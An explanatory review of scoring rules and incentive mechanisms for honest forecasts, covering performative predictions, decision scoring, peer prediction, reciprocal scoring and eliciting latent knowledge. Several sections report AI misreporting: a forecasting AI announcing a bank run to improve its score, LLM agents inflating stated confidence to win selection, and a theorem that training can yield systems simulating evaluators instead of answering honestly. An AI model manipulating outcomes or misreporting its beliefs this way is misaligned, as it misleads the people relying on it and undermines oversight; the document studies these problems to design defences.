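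The V-shaped payoff, however, is proper but not strictly proper. All reports on the same side of the initial belief earn the same amount, so the analyst has no reason to distinguish between 60% and 90%. A questioner who wants the exact probability can combine the two payoffs. In the project example, putting 90% of the budget into the V-shaped payoff and 10% into the quadratic one makes the exact probability the only best report and still rewards research with about $23.

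Li and colleagues' analyst either does the research or doesn't, but in practice forecasters can often choose how much to do. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) studies an expert who must forecast tomorrow's flip of a biased coin and can flip it as often as they like today, at a fixed cost per flip. Every proper score leads the expert to report their estimate honestly, but some lead them to flip the coin more often, and so form a more precise estimate, than others.

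The best payoff also depends on the questioner's aim. In a model by Fan Wu, the forecaster chooses how precisely to measure a continuous quantity, and the questioner wants as much precision as possible. The best payoff in this model is the whole budget if the report is close enough to the outcome and nothing otherwise, much like the rainfall bonus in Frongillo's story.

For more than two outcomes, Li and colleagues' solution is to offer the analyst a menu of bets. For a football match, the analyst can choose any payments for a win, a draw and a loss, as long as each is within the budget and their average under the initial probabilities doesn't exceed a set limit. After doing the research, the analyst assigns the largest possible payment to the result whose probability has risen most in proportion to its initial value, then to the next, until the average reaches the limit.

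*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* extends these results to the risk-averse forecasters described earlier. For a yes-or-no event, the best payoff again has a single corner at the initial belief and depends only on that belief and on θ. Risk aversion can make people more willing to do research. In the project example, an analyst who values a coin flip for $100 at $41.50 would pay up to $26.30 for the research, slightly more than a risk-neutral analyst, because it makes winning the $100 more certain as well as more likely. The amount falls towards zero for extremely risk-averse analysts, because they might still receive nothing after the research.

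## Forecasts that change decisions and outcomes

Many forecasts are performative, meaning that they change the probability of what they predict. Suppose a newspaper reports a probability r that petrol stations will run dry this weekend. Worried readers fill their tanks, and the true probability becomes 0.2 + 0.5r. Only a report of 0.4 is still correct after readers react, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Mathematicians call such a report a fixed point.

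The quadratic score pays more for a false report. If q is the probability after publication, the expected score is

−(r − q)² − q(1 − q).

The first part penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises unpredictability, which this forecaster, unlike an ordinary one, can reduce.

| Report r | Probability after publication q | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from unpredictability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
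| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | −0.30 |

The expected score is −0.2 − 0.1r, so the newspaper gets its best expected score by reporting zero. That report is 20 percentage points too low, but it calms readers and makes the weekend's outcome easier to predict. Under the logarithmic score, reporting zero would risk an infinite penalty, and the best report is about 18%, which leads to a true probability of about 29%.

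*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies this model, in which the probability drifts from an initial value towards the forecast. Under any strictly proper score that treats the event and its absence alike, the initial value is the best report only if it is 0, 0.5 or 1. Otherwise, forecasters exaggerate by reporting a number further from 0.5 than the initial value. In another of Chan's models, confident forecasts pull the probability back towards 0.5, as when supporters of a candidate who is forecast to win easily don't bother to vote. Forecasters then report numbers that are too close to 0.5.

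Chan also considers audits that punish false reports. If the expected penalty in the petrol example is k/2 times the squared distance from 0.4, the best report is 0.3 for k = 1 and 0.39 for k = 10. No finite k makes 0.4 the best report. Combining the same audits with a fixed salary does, because the forecaster then gains nothing by making the event more predictable. But the auditor needs a way to know what the honest forecast would have been, and Chan finds it unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

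### How large the error can be

The tangent construction shows what determines the size of the error. Let f(r) be the event's probability after a report of r. With a score built from the curve G, the expected payoff is

G(r) + G'(r)(f(r) − r).

At a best report between 0 and 1, the slope of this expression is zero, which gives

r − f(r) = f'(r) × G'(r) / G''(r).

The forecast is therefore correct only if a small change in the report would not affect the probability, or if the curve G is flat at that point. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that both conditions are rare. If f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report is almost never a fixed point.

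The same formula limits the error. For the quadratic score, G'(r)/G''(r) is r − 0.5, so the error is at most half of the forecast's influence. If raising the forecast by ten percentage points never moves the probability by more than two, the best report is off by at most ten points. In simulations with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found cases that reach this limit whenever the influence is one half or less. They also simulated 948 random situations with five outcomes, where the average distance between the reported and true distributions was 0.10, well below the general limit.

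With only two outcomes, the questioner can make the error as small as desired by choosing a curve G whose ratio G'/G'' is small everywhere. For the exponential curve G(r) = e^(Kr), this ratio is 1/K. With K = 50, the newspaper does best by reporting 42%, and the true probability is then 41%.

This accuracy requires very uneven penalties. With the same curve, a small error at a probability of 75% lowers the expected score about 70 billion times as much as an equally small error at 25%. A human expert paid by the score would have a huge sum at stake in the first case and almost nothing in the second, and a model trained on it might learn very little about the lower probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every proper score with such a guarantee has this problem. With three outcomes, no proper score can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. When the forecast's influence is small,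 the lowest limit on the error that a questioner can guarantee shrinks no faster than the influence does.

### Several correct forecasts, or none

A correct forecast can still be a harmful one. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts a run on a bank. In their example, the probability of a run after a report of r is

r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9),

so reports of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. Under the quadratic score, correctly reporting 10% has an expected score of −0.09. The AI does better by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run 94.6% likely and raises the expected score to −0.054. The exponential score with K = 50 removes most of the inaccuracy, but the best report is then about 93%, close to the worst of the three fixed points. A falling exponential curve would favour the lowest one instead, so the questioner has to know in advance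 which outcome is preferable.

These calculations assume that the forecaster takes its own influence into account. A forecaster that instead treats the latest probability as given, and updates its report to match, would move from 0 to 0.2, then 0.3, 0.35 and so on towards 0.4 in the petrol example. In the bank example, it would settle at 10% if it started below 60%, and at 90% if it started above. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training methods lead to such fixed points under suitable conditions, as do prediction markets in which each trader has little influence. This matters for proposals to make advanced AI safer by restricting it to predictions. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) warns that a model might learn to exploit its influence even if the training method doesn't directly reward this, for example by searching for whichever prediction will score best.

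Sometimes no forecast can be correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19. If the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, the government orders social distancing and there are few infections. Otherwise, it does nothing and there are many. Any forecast above one half is therefore too high, and any other forecast is too low.

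The forecaster can avoid this problem by making a separate forecast for each policy, such as many infections without distancing and few with it. Both forecasts are correct whatever the government does. Climate scientists similarly predict temperatures for several emissions scenarios. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the policy, and nothing else affects both policy and outcome. If people also read the forecast and voluntarily stay at home, the forecasts for each policy are still performative. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the questioner knows only which variables influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the condition (here, the policy) separates the forecast from the outcome in this way.

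### Steering the decision

Conditional forecasts give forecasters a new way to gain by lying, because the questioner sees only what happens under the chosen action. Suppose a hospital will use whichever of two treatments has the higher forecast success rate. Treatment A works for 50% of patients and treatment B for 25%. If the forecaster reports both rates honestly, the hospital chooses A and the expected quadratic score is −0.25. If the forecaster claims that A works for only 20%, the hospital chooses B and the expected score rises to −0.19. Nobody discovers the lie, because the forecast for B is correct and no patient receives A.

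This example comes from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. They proved that no symmetric score (one that treats all outcomes alike) reliably leads to the best action if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast. With two outcomes, this is because the curve G of a symmetric, strictly proper score is lowest at 50%, so a correct forecast of 25% always has a higher expected payoff than a correct forecast of 50%.

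Boeken and colleagues extend the impossibility to more general ways that decisions can react to forecasts. A decision process might choose the action that is harder to predict whenever the forecast is nearly correct. The forecaster then has a reason to misstate even the forecast for the action that is taken. Ordinary proper scores can't prevent this if the questioner knows nothing about how forecasts affect decisions.

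One of their remedies is to score only the inaccuracy and leave out the unpredictability. This requires at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast and action. For two outcomes y₁ and y₂, their method amounts to paying

−(y₁ − r)(y₂ − r).

If each outcome is 1 with probability q, the expected payment is −(r − q)². In the petrol example, the best report is therefore 0.4, provided the same forecast applies to two similar towns whose shortages are independent. All correct forecasts have an expected payment of zero, so the forecaster no longer gains by making the outcome more predictable. In the hospital example, the forecaster also gains nothing by steering the choice towards B, but has no incentive to be honest about the treatment that nobody receives. The method doesn't work for an event that happens only once, such as the failure of a particular bank.

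### Choosing actions at random

The hospital could instead give both treatments some chance of being used. In 2011, Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and two co-authors showed how to make honest forecasts optimal for every action in this way. If the hospital chooses treatment a with probability D(a), it divides the forecaster's score by D(a). The expected payoff is then

sum over all a of D(a) × (expected score for a) / D(a),

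which is just the sum of the expected scores. The forecaster can still influence the probabilities D(a) but gains nothing by doing so. In the example, reporting 20% for treatment A lowers the expected payoff by 0.09, the squared error, even if the hospital then chooses A only one time in a hundred. Frongillo and Kash include scores of this kind among the special cases of their general theorem on truthful payoffs.

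The drawback is that the hospital must sometimes use a treatment it believes is worse. It must also know the probabilities it used, and Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether an unbiased estimate of the weights would be enough. Very small probabilities make the forecaster's payoff extremely variable, because a treatment chosen one time in a thousand has its score multiplied by a thousand. Hudson adds that people can't always commit to taking a terrible action if chance selects it, and that training an AI with very rare actions would take a lot of data.

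### Paying for good decisions

The hospital can also give the forecaster a share in the result. Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result depends on the score being symmetric, so the hospital can avoid it by using a curve G that rises with the chance of success. With G(r) = r², the forecaster receives 2r − r² if the chosen treatment works and −r² if it doesn't. An honest forecast earns 0.25 on average when the hospital chooses A and about 0.06 when it chooses B, so the forecaster wants the hospital to choose A.

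*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies payoffs for an expert who recommends an action and predicts what will happen if the decision maker takes it. The simplest payoff is a fixed share of the decision maker's benefit. An expert paid this way will recommend the best action, but has no reason to give exact probabilities as long as the recommendation stays the same.

The other remedy from Boeken and colleagues fills this gap by adding a small proper score. Suppose a successful treatment is worth 1 and a failure 0, and the hospital pays

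y + 0.2 × [1 − (r − y)²],

where r is the forecast for the treatment it used. An honest forecaster expects 0.65, and one who steers the hospital towards B expects about 0.41. The accuracy payment can vary by at most 0.2, which isn't enough to make up for a difference of 0.25 in the chance of success. The hospital therefore has to know a lower limit on how much the treatments differ in value. If two treatments are nearly equal, it has to make the accuracy payment very small.

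Hudson objects that rewarding an expert for good results requires the decision maker to specify what counts as good, which is often difficult. The decision maker could instead judge the result afterwards, but that fails if the action changes their preferences or makes it harder to judge honestly. The predicted probabilities may also be useful beyond the immediate decision.

### Experts with a stake in the decision

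The hospital's forecaster cared only about the payment, but real experts often prefer one decision to another. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) describes a mayor who plans to hold a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall if rain is too likely. Her weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and receives a kickback if she rents it.

Suppose she rents the hall if the forecast is at least 40%, the kickback is $20, and she pays the forecaster 100 × [1 − (r − y)²] dollars. A forecaster who believes that rain is 30% likely loses only $1 on average by reporting 40%, and gains the $20 kickback. Even a forecaster who is sure of dry weather would report 40%, because this lowers the payment by only $16.

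The mayor can solve this by subtracting the kickback from the forecaster's payment whenever she rents the hall. The forecaster's total income is then the ordinary score, so an honest report is best. Boutilier proves that every truthful payoff for such an expert is a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision. The forecaster doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold in advance, but does need to know that she will make the deduction and be able to check afterwards what she decided.

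The payment must also be high enough for the expert to take part. If the mayor paid a tenth as much and still deducted $20, a forecaster who expected her to rent the hall anyway would prefer to say nothing and keep the kickback. To prevent this, an honest report must earn the expert at least as much as they would get from their favourite decision. Boutilier therefore advises decision makers to look for experts whose interests are similar to their own or small compared with the decision's stakes. Another option is to use an employee who is required to give a forecast.

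If the mayor doesn't know the exact kickback, she can't guarantee honesty. Suppose she deducts $19 instead of $20. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is between 30% and 40% will still exaggerate it, because doing so costs less than the $1 of the kickback that remains. Boutilier shows that such errors do limited damage, because they happen near the 40% threshold, where the mayor has little preference between the park and the hall. She can also reduce them with a score that penalises errors more heavily near that threshold.

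### AI agents competing to be heard

Some software systems combine several language models, called agents, each of which suggests an answer or a piece of evidence. A coordinator collects each agent's stated confidence and passes on only the suggestions with the highest. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents in such a system have the same incentive as the mayor's forecaster. If being selected is worth b and an agent must raise its report by d to be selected, the agent gains by exaggerating under the quadratic score whenever b is greater than d² times the weight on the score. However large the weight is, an agent close enough to the cutoff gains by exaggerating.

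Zhou and colleagues tested this with six agents and 200 web-search tasks, selecting two agents for each task. The agents ran on two Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent first stated its confidence in a fixed suggestion, which they treated as its belief, and then reported again under various payoffs described in its instructions. When selection brought a reward, reported confidence averaged 22 percentage points higher than under a neutral repetition of the question, and 96% of the agents that could cross the cutoff by exaggerating did so. Adding a quadratic score reduced the increase to 7 points, but 52% still crossed the cutoff.

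In another test, the agents could look up the expected payoff of each possible report before choosing one. With the quadratic score alone, reports differed from the initial beliefs by 33 points on average, and no selection matched the one that honest reports would have produced. When the payoff also subtracted the benefit of being selected, as Boutilier recommends, the average difference fell to 0.7 points and 92.5% of the selections matched.

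Zhou and colleagues propose a more elaborate payoff that also rewards a selected agent if its suggestion proves relevant and penalizes it for displacing others. This adds a penalty for selecting the wrong agents to the one for an inaccurate report. In the test with the lookup tool, this payoff matched the honest selection 85.5% of the time, less often than the simpler one. It did better when a program chose the reports using slightly inaccurate estimates of the payoffs, reducing errors that changed the selection from 18.6% to 11.2%.

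To save effort, the coordinator can check a random sample of suggestions, including rejected ones, and scale up the payoffs for those it checks. Honest reports remain best on average, but checking only 10% of suggestions multiplied the variance of payments by 15 in the web-search tasks. Both payoffs also depend on knowing the benefit of selection precisely. In one test, both would have produced matching selections every time with the correct figure, but a 5% error reduced the share of matching selections to 46.5% for the elaborate payoff and about 15% for the simpler one.

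### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution to Othman and Sandholm's problem uses at least two forecasters and pays each one

own score − average score of the others.

Witkowski and colleagues use the same comparison in their lottery for forecasting contests, but its purpose here is to stop forecasters from steering the decision. If a forecaster gets the hospital to choose a more predictable treatment, everyone's score rises and the difference between forecasters' scores stays the same.

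The decision maker also has to prevent one forecaster from making the best action look worse than it is. In Hudson's main version, the decision maker judges each action by the most favourable forecast anyone gave for it. Suppose one forecaster falsely reports 20% for treatment A and the other honestly reports 50%. The hospital still chooses A, and the dishonest forecaster expects to lose 0.09 to the honest one under the quadratic score. If both report 20%, the hospital chooses B and both expect zero, but either could gain 0.09 by reporting honestly instead. Overstating the chances of B doesn't help either, because the hospital would choose B and reveal the error.

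Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only their own report, the decision maker takes the best action and all forecasts for that action are honest. Among symmetric payoffs, only those in which one forecaster's gain is another's loss can achieve this. Forecasts for the other actions can still be wrong, but not so wrong that a rival could profit by getting the decision maker to take one of those actions. To get honest forecasts for several actions, she can choose among them at random. Unlike in Chen and Kash's method, she can leave out actions she would never accept. When there are many actions, she can repeatedly divide the list in half and ask which half to keep, so choosing among 1,000 actions takes about ten comparisons.

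The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. If they honestly disagree, a decision maker who always believes the most favourable forecast will often follow whoever is too optimistic. With two forecasters, she can instead average their forecasts if her preferences meet a standard consistency condition, but the proof still assumes that the forecasters share the same information. Hudson lists relaxing this assumption as future work. The assumption is less of a problem if both forecasts come from the same AI model.

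Hudson tested the method only on small neural networks in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded the networks for influencing the decision. Under an ordinary score, they got better at predicting the outcome of the chosen action, but after an initial improvement their forecasts across all actions got worse and the decision maker stopped benefiting. When networks trained against a copy of themselves, their forecasts across all actions and the decision maker's results both kept improving. Competition also removed manipulation a network had already learned. It worked fastest when the two forecasts came from slightly different versions of the same network.

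### Choosing which outcomes to predict

All these methods assume that the decision maker knows which outcomes to ask about. If she leaves out an important one, honest forecasts may still lead her to a bad decision. But a list of every possible outcome would be too long to use. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (December 2026), Hudson, Sosis and Petrov look for payoffs that make AI forecasters provide a short list containing every outcome that matters.

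In their example, a manager is deciding whether to replace old software. The table gives each outcome's value to her and its probability under each choice.

| Outcome | Value | Keep the old software | Install the new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

When the forecast lists all four outcomes separately, the old software is slightly better, at 7.6 against 7.45. When a forecast combines two outcomes, the manager assumes they are equally likely. Combining the two successes doesn't change her decision. If the forecast also combines the two failures, the new software looks better, at 7.75 against 7.4, because the forecast no longer shows that the new software's failures are mostly major.

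No payoff can reliably make a single forecaster provide the right level of detail. Sometimes a forecast with no detail is enough, so it must have the highest payoff in those cases. But the manager can't tell from such a forecast whether it leaves out something important, so she would have to pay just as much for it when it does.

With two forecasters, she can ask the first for a list of outcomes and let the second divide some of them further. Both have an incentive to keep the list short, but if the second forecaster's extra detail changes her decision, the first has to pay the second a large penalty. In equilibrium, the first forecaster gives the shortest list for which further detail would not change her decision. For the software, that list has three outcomes: success, minor failure and major failure.

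In another version, the first forecaster can reply with more detail and recover the penalty if this changes the decision back. This version produces the shortest list that leads to the same decision as full information. If the manager keeps the old software by default, the first forecaster does not need to give her any detail. The second could make the new software look better by separating success from failure, but the first would then separate minor failures from major ones, change the decision back and recover the penalty.

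Hudson and colleagues first tried the second-opinion method on images of handwritten digits. They trained a model to reveal as few pixels as possible to another model, the judge, which had to recognise the digit. After training, the first model revealed about 35 of the 784 pixels on average, and the judge was right more than 98.5% of the time.

They then asked language models to choose tests to help a judge decide which of two computer programs was better. The judge saw only the tests and their results. When asked for tests without further instructions, Claude Opus 5 gave nearly 14 on average. Strong requests for brevity reduced this to just under two, but the judge then made worse decisions. Explaining either payoff scheme to the model led to fewer tests and more accurate decisions than the ordinary instructions did. The model answered only once, so no second forecaster challenged its list.

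Training open-source models on the rewards gave mixed results. After training, six of the eight models chose fewer tests, mostly with little change in the judge's accuracy, but one model became significantly less accurate. The smallest model chose more tests, apparently because the task was too hard for it to learn the scheme.

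## Questions whose answers cannot be checked

Every payoff so far has used an outcome that the questioner eventually observes. Some outcomes come too late to be used, such as the number of people that pandemics will kill over the next century. Others never happen, such as the number of deaths a country would have had under a policy it didn't adopt. A questioner may also be unable to judge an answer, for example if a piece of code contains an error too subtle for them to find.

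A proper score still works if answers are checked only occasionally, because scaling down the expected payoff doesn't change the best report. But the chance of payment must not depend on the outcome. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of an employee who reports a probability r that their firm will go bankrupt. The firm can pay 1 − r² if it survives but nothing if it goes bankrupt, so the best report is zero, whatever the employee believes. Forecasters of a global catastrophe have the same incentive to report zero.

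Conditional forecasts don't always show what effect a policy would have. As Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reciprocal Scoring*, a forecaster may expect more Covid-19 deaths in a year with a mask mandate than in a year without one, even if they think masks save lives, because governments are more likely to impose mandates in bad years. The questioner can instead ask what would happen if the mandate began immediately and everything else stayed the same. But if the government doesn't impose the mandate, nobody will find out the answer.

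### Scoring one person against another

The questioner could ask several people and pay those who agree. In a 2004 computer game by Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish, two players saw the same picture and earned points if they gave it the same label. This produced many useful labels, but a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player is more likely to write that. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, ask which American state is closest to Africa. The answer is Maine, but someone who knows this and is paid for agreement should say Florida, because most people will.

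Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed a better method called peer prediction. It treats each person's answer as a forecast of someone else's answer and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A buyer has an 85% chance of liking a good product and a 45% chance of liking a bad one, so the overall chance that a buyer likes the product is 65%.

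Suppose Ann buys the product and dislikes it. Her experience is evidence that the product is bad, so by Bayes' rule the chance that another buyer, Ben, likes it falls to 54%. If she had liked it, that chance would be 71%. Ann only has to say whether she liked the product. The questioner converts her answer into the corresponding probability that Ben likes it, then pays her that forecast's logarithmic score against Ben's answer.

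| Ann's answer | Score if Ben says "liked" | Score if Ben says "disliked" | Ann's expected score if she disliked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Disliked" | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.69 |
| "Liked" | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |

If Ben is honest, Ann does best to be honest too. Paying her just for agreeing with Ben would have led her to say "liked", because she still thinks he probably liked the product.

The method works only if the questioner knows all the probabilities in the example and Ann and Ben believe the same ones. Even then, honesty is best for Ann only if she expects Ben to be honest.

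### When everyone gives the same answer

Suppose Ben says "liked" about every product. Ann then earns −0.34 for saying "liked" and −0.62 for saying "disliked", so she should always say "liked" as well. This is an equilibrium in which their answers give no information about the product. Each of them also earns more than by being honest, which pays about −0.63 on average. Always saying "disliked" is another equilibrium, but it pays each of them less than honesty does, −0.78.

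People can find such equilibria. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a simple peer prediction game repeatedly and could see the possible payments. They soon coordinated on untruthful answers that paid more. Workers who received a fixed payment were more truthful. However, the experiment favoured the fixed payment, because coordination was easy and honest answers took no effort.

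### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the need for the questioner to know the probabilities in advance. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. They earn one score for the accuracy of the prediction and another for the answer itself:

ln(actual share giving that answer / average predicted share).

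The average here is a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the predictions. The formula rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, even if only a minority gives them.

The method works because people treat their own experience as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose a large group of buyers rates the product in the earlier example. Ann dislikes it, so she thinks there is a 79% chance that it is bad. If it is bad, 55% of buyers will dislike it, but the average prediction will be only about 38%, because the buyers who liked it expect fewer complaints. Saying "disliked" would then score 0.38. If the product is good, the same answer would score −0.73. Ann therefore expects to score 0.15 by saying "disliked" and −0.19 by saying "liked", even though she thinks a majority may well have liked it.

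The truth serum assumes that everyone starts with the same probabilities, and that people with the same opinion draw the same conclusions from it. The original version also needs a large group. Even when these conditions hold, honesty is only one equilibrium, and Lehmann reports that other equilibria can pay at least as well.

In most experiments with the truth serum, researchers have told participants that honest answers will earn the most, without explaining the formula. Weaver and Prelec did this in a 2013 study of charitable giving. People who really had to donate gave 44% of their earnings, while those who were asked a hypothetical question said they would give 77%. The hypothetical figure fell to 47% when participants were told that honest answers would earn the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and argues that it tests the assurance rather than the formula, since it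 would work equally well if the researchers never calculated a score. The assurance can also be false, because honest answers earn the most only if the formula's assumptions hold and other people are honest. Another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments offers some evidence for the formula itself. Participants who received no assurance but saw their scores after each question gradually stopped claiming to recognise made-up names.

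### Comparing answers to many questions

A questioner who asks the same people about many similar things can make uninformative answers worthless. Yuqing Kong's determinant mechanism does this by measuring how closely two people's answers are related. For yes/no answers, the measure is

D = P(both say yes) × P(both say no) − P(only Ann says yes) × P(only Ben says yes).

If Ann and Ben honestly rate many products like the one above, D is 0.4625 × 0.1625 − 0.1875 × 0.1875 = 0.04. If either always gives the same answer, D is zero. If Ann says "liked" for half the products she disliked, D falls to 0.02.

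The questioner divides the products into two sets, estimates D from each set, multiplies the two estimates and pays in proportion to the result. The expected payment is therefore proportional to D², and Ann's false answers cut it to a quarter. Frongillo and Waggoner say that the mechanism achieves the strongest possible kind of truthfulness with a fixed number of questions. That number is at least twice the number of possible answers, so if each question has ten options, the mechanism needs at least 20 questions.

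Kong's mechanism assumes that the questions are alike before anyone answers them and that each person uses the same method for all of them. It also can't detect someone who consistently swaps "liked" and "disliked", because the swap reverses the sign of both estimates and leaves their product unchanged.

A more serious problem arises if people can choose what to look at. Kong and Schoenebeck describe students who grade essays. A student can read an essay carefully and get a noisy impression of its quality, or check only the writing, which is quicker and gives a less noisy signal. In their example, two careful graders agree 58% of the time, and two who check only the writing agree 82% of the time. With the same figures, D is 0.04 for the careful pair and 0.16 for the pair who check only the writing, so Kong's mechanism would pay the second pair 16 times as much. Even a student whose partner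 grades carefully would earn 44% more by checking only the writing, since good writing and good quality usually go together.

Kong and Schoenebeck's solution assumes that experts know what less careful people will say. For example, a careful grader can report both an essay's quality and the grade someone would give it after a quick look. The questioner then pays more for the information that the quick reader would miss. Some of their mechanisms require the questioner to know in advance which kinds of information are harder to obtain.

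### Correcting for unreliable answers

Surrogate scores, which Frongillo and Waggoner credit to a 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues, use other people's answers as an unreliable substitute for the outcome and correct for the errors. Suppose a reference answer z to a yes/no question is right with probability a, whichever answer is true. The questioner pays

[a × S(r, z) − (1 − a) × S(r, opposite of z)] / (2a − 1),

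where S is any proper score. Averaged over the errors in z, this equals the score that the forecaster would have received for the true outcome.

For example, suppose a is 80% and a forecaster reports 90% under the quadratic score. The surrogate score is 0.257 if the reference answer is yes and −1.077 if it is no. If the truth is yes, the average is 0.8 × 0.257 − 0.2 × 1.077 = −0.01, which equals the ordinary quadratic score. The payments vary much more than they would under the ordinary score. If the reference answer is no better than a coin flip, the formula divides by zero.

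The questioner has to know *a* or estimate it from many similar questions. The errors must also be unrelated to the forecaster's information, given the true answer. A mistake everyone shares breaks this assumption, because the forecaster can predict it.

Scores of this kind can also help identify good forecasters before any outcomes are known. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) tested this on 14 sets of real forecasts. According to Lehmann, combining only the forecasts of the top-scoring tenth of forecasters slightly improved accuracy in many of the sets, and five peer scores did about equally well.

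### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring, a method from Karger, Monrad and colleagues, is much easier to explain. The questioner divides skilled forecasters into two separate teams and pays each forecaster according to how accurately they predict the other team's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, their best prediction of its median is their own best estimate of the truth.

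This is still an agreement game. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same figure for pandemic deaths over the next century. They can all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Each is an equilibrium, but only the last remains one if everyone knows that at least one of them will do the serious modelling and believes that anyone who does it will reach the same figure. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* similarly describes the most accurate answer as the natural one to settle on if all the teams expect the others to aim for accuracy.

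Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as Covid-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of the month. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments), and a control group had no incentive to be accurate. The table shows the median accuracy in each group, measured in standard deviations of the control group, with signs reversed so that higher is better.

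| Group | Accuracy of median forecasts | Accuracy of all five reported quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Scored against outcomes | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Control | 0.34 | 0.32 |

Both incentives clearly beat the control condition. Reciprocal scoring matched ordinary scoring on the main measure and was slightly worse on the other (p = 0.03). But Lehmann notes that the participants were predicting a panel of better forecasters, whose own prizes depended on real outcomes. This gave the participants a stronger reason to aim for the truth than two equally skilled teams would have when predicting each other.

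In the second study, two such teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American Covid-19 deaths. They ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. But agreeing didn't make them accurate. In August 2020, their combined median forecast for that year's deaths was 280,000 if no new policy was adopted, but the actual figure was almost 379,000. They also ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, although several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. In an anonymous survey, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

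In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend reciprocal scoring for catastrophes that could end or permanently damage civilisation. A questioner can pay forecasters as soon as both teams have answered, so payment doesn't depend on a disaster happening or on anyone surviving it. Karger and his colleagues argue that even modest improvements in forecasting, limited to planning one to five years ahead, could save a great many lives.

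The incentive is weakest for people who disagree with the consensus. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5% but is sure that the other team's median will be 1%. A quadratic payoff then makes 1% the forecaster's best report. Forecasters also gain nothing by using private information, such as an obscure article that the other team hasn't seen. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. Large teams don't help when a forecaster holds a judgement that the other team is likely to reject.

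### Why feedback cannot guarantee an honest AI

An AI system may know things that its developers can't check. Researchers call the problem of training it to report these things honestly "eliciting latent knowledge", where "latent" means hidden from the people asking. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved that a broad class of training methods can't guarantee honest reports.

They define an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable, given its own model of the world and what it has observed. The AI weather reporter in their main example receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and the developers can check its answers about those. Nobody measured sunshine, so the developers have to rely on an evaluator's best guess to reward answers about it.

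Suppose the evaluator infers sunshine from the temperature, and this happens to be right on every day used in training. An honest system, which reports its own best guess about the sunshine, would then earn full marks. So would a system that predicts what the evaluator will conclude, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator. Both give the same answers throughout training, so the feedback favours neither. On a hot but overcast day after training, the honest system infers from the other measurements that it is cloudy, while the simulator says that it is sunny, as the evaluator would.

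The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation, and that the training method doesn't favour one system over another when both perform perfectly in training. Such a method may produce the simulator. More correct feedback of the same kind doesn't help, because both systems' answers already match it.

A second theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the system can learn to predict those mistakes, then under some technical conditions every system that maximises its reward is a simulator. Random mistakes are less harmful because the system can't predict them, so the true answer may still be its best guess at the evaluator's verdict.

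The first theorem shows only that training may produce a simulator, not how likely this is. Indifference is therefore its most important assumption. If developers had good evidence that their training method favours honest systems, perhaps because honesty is simpler to learn, the theorem would not apply. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that the system isn't mistaken about what it observes. Dropping these assumptions would probably make the problem harder, since a system might have no concept that matches the question.

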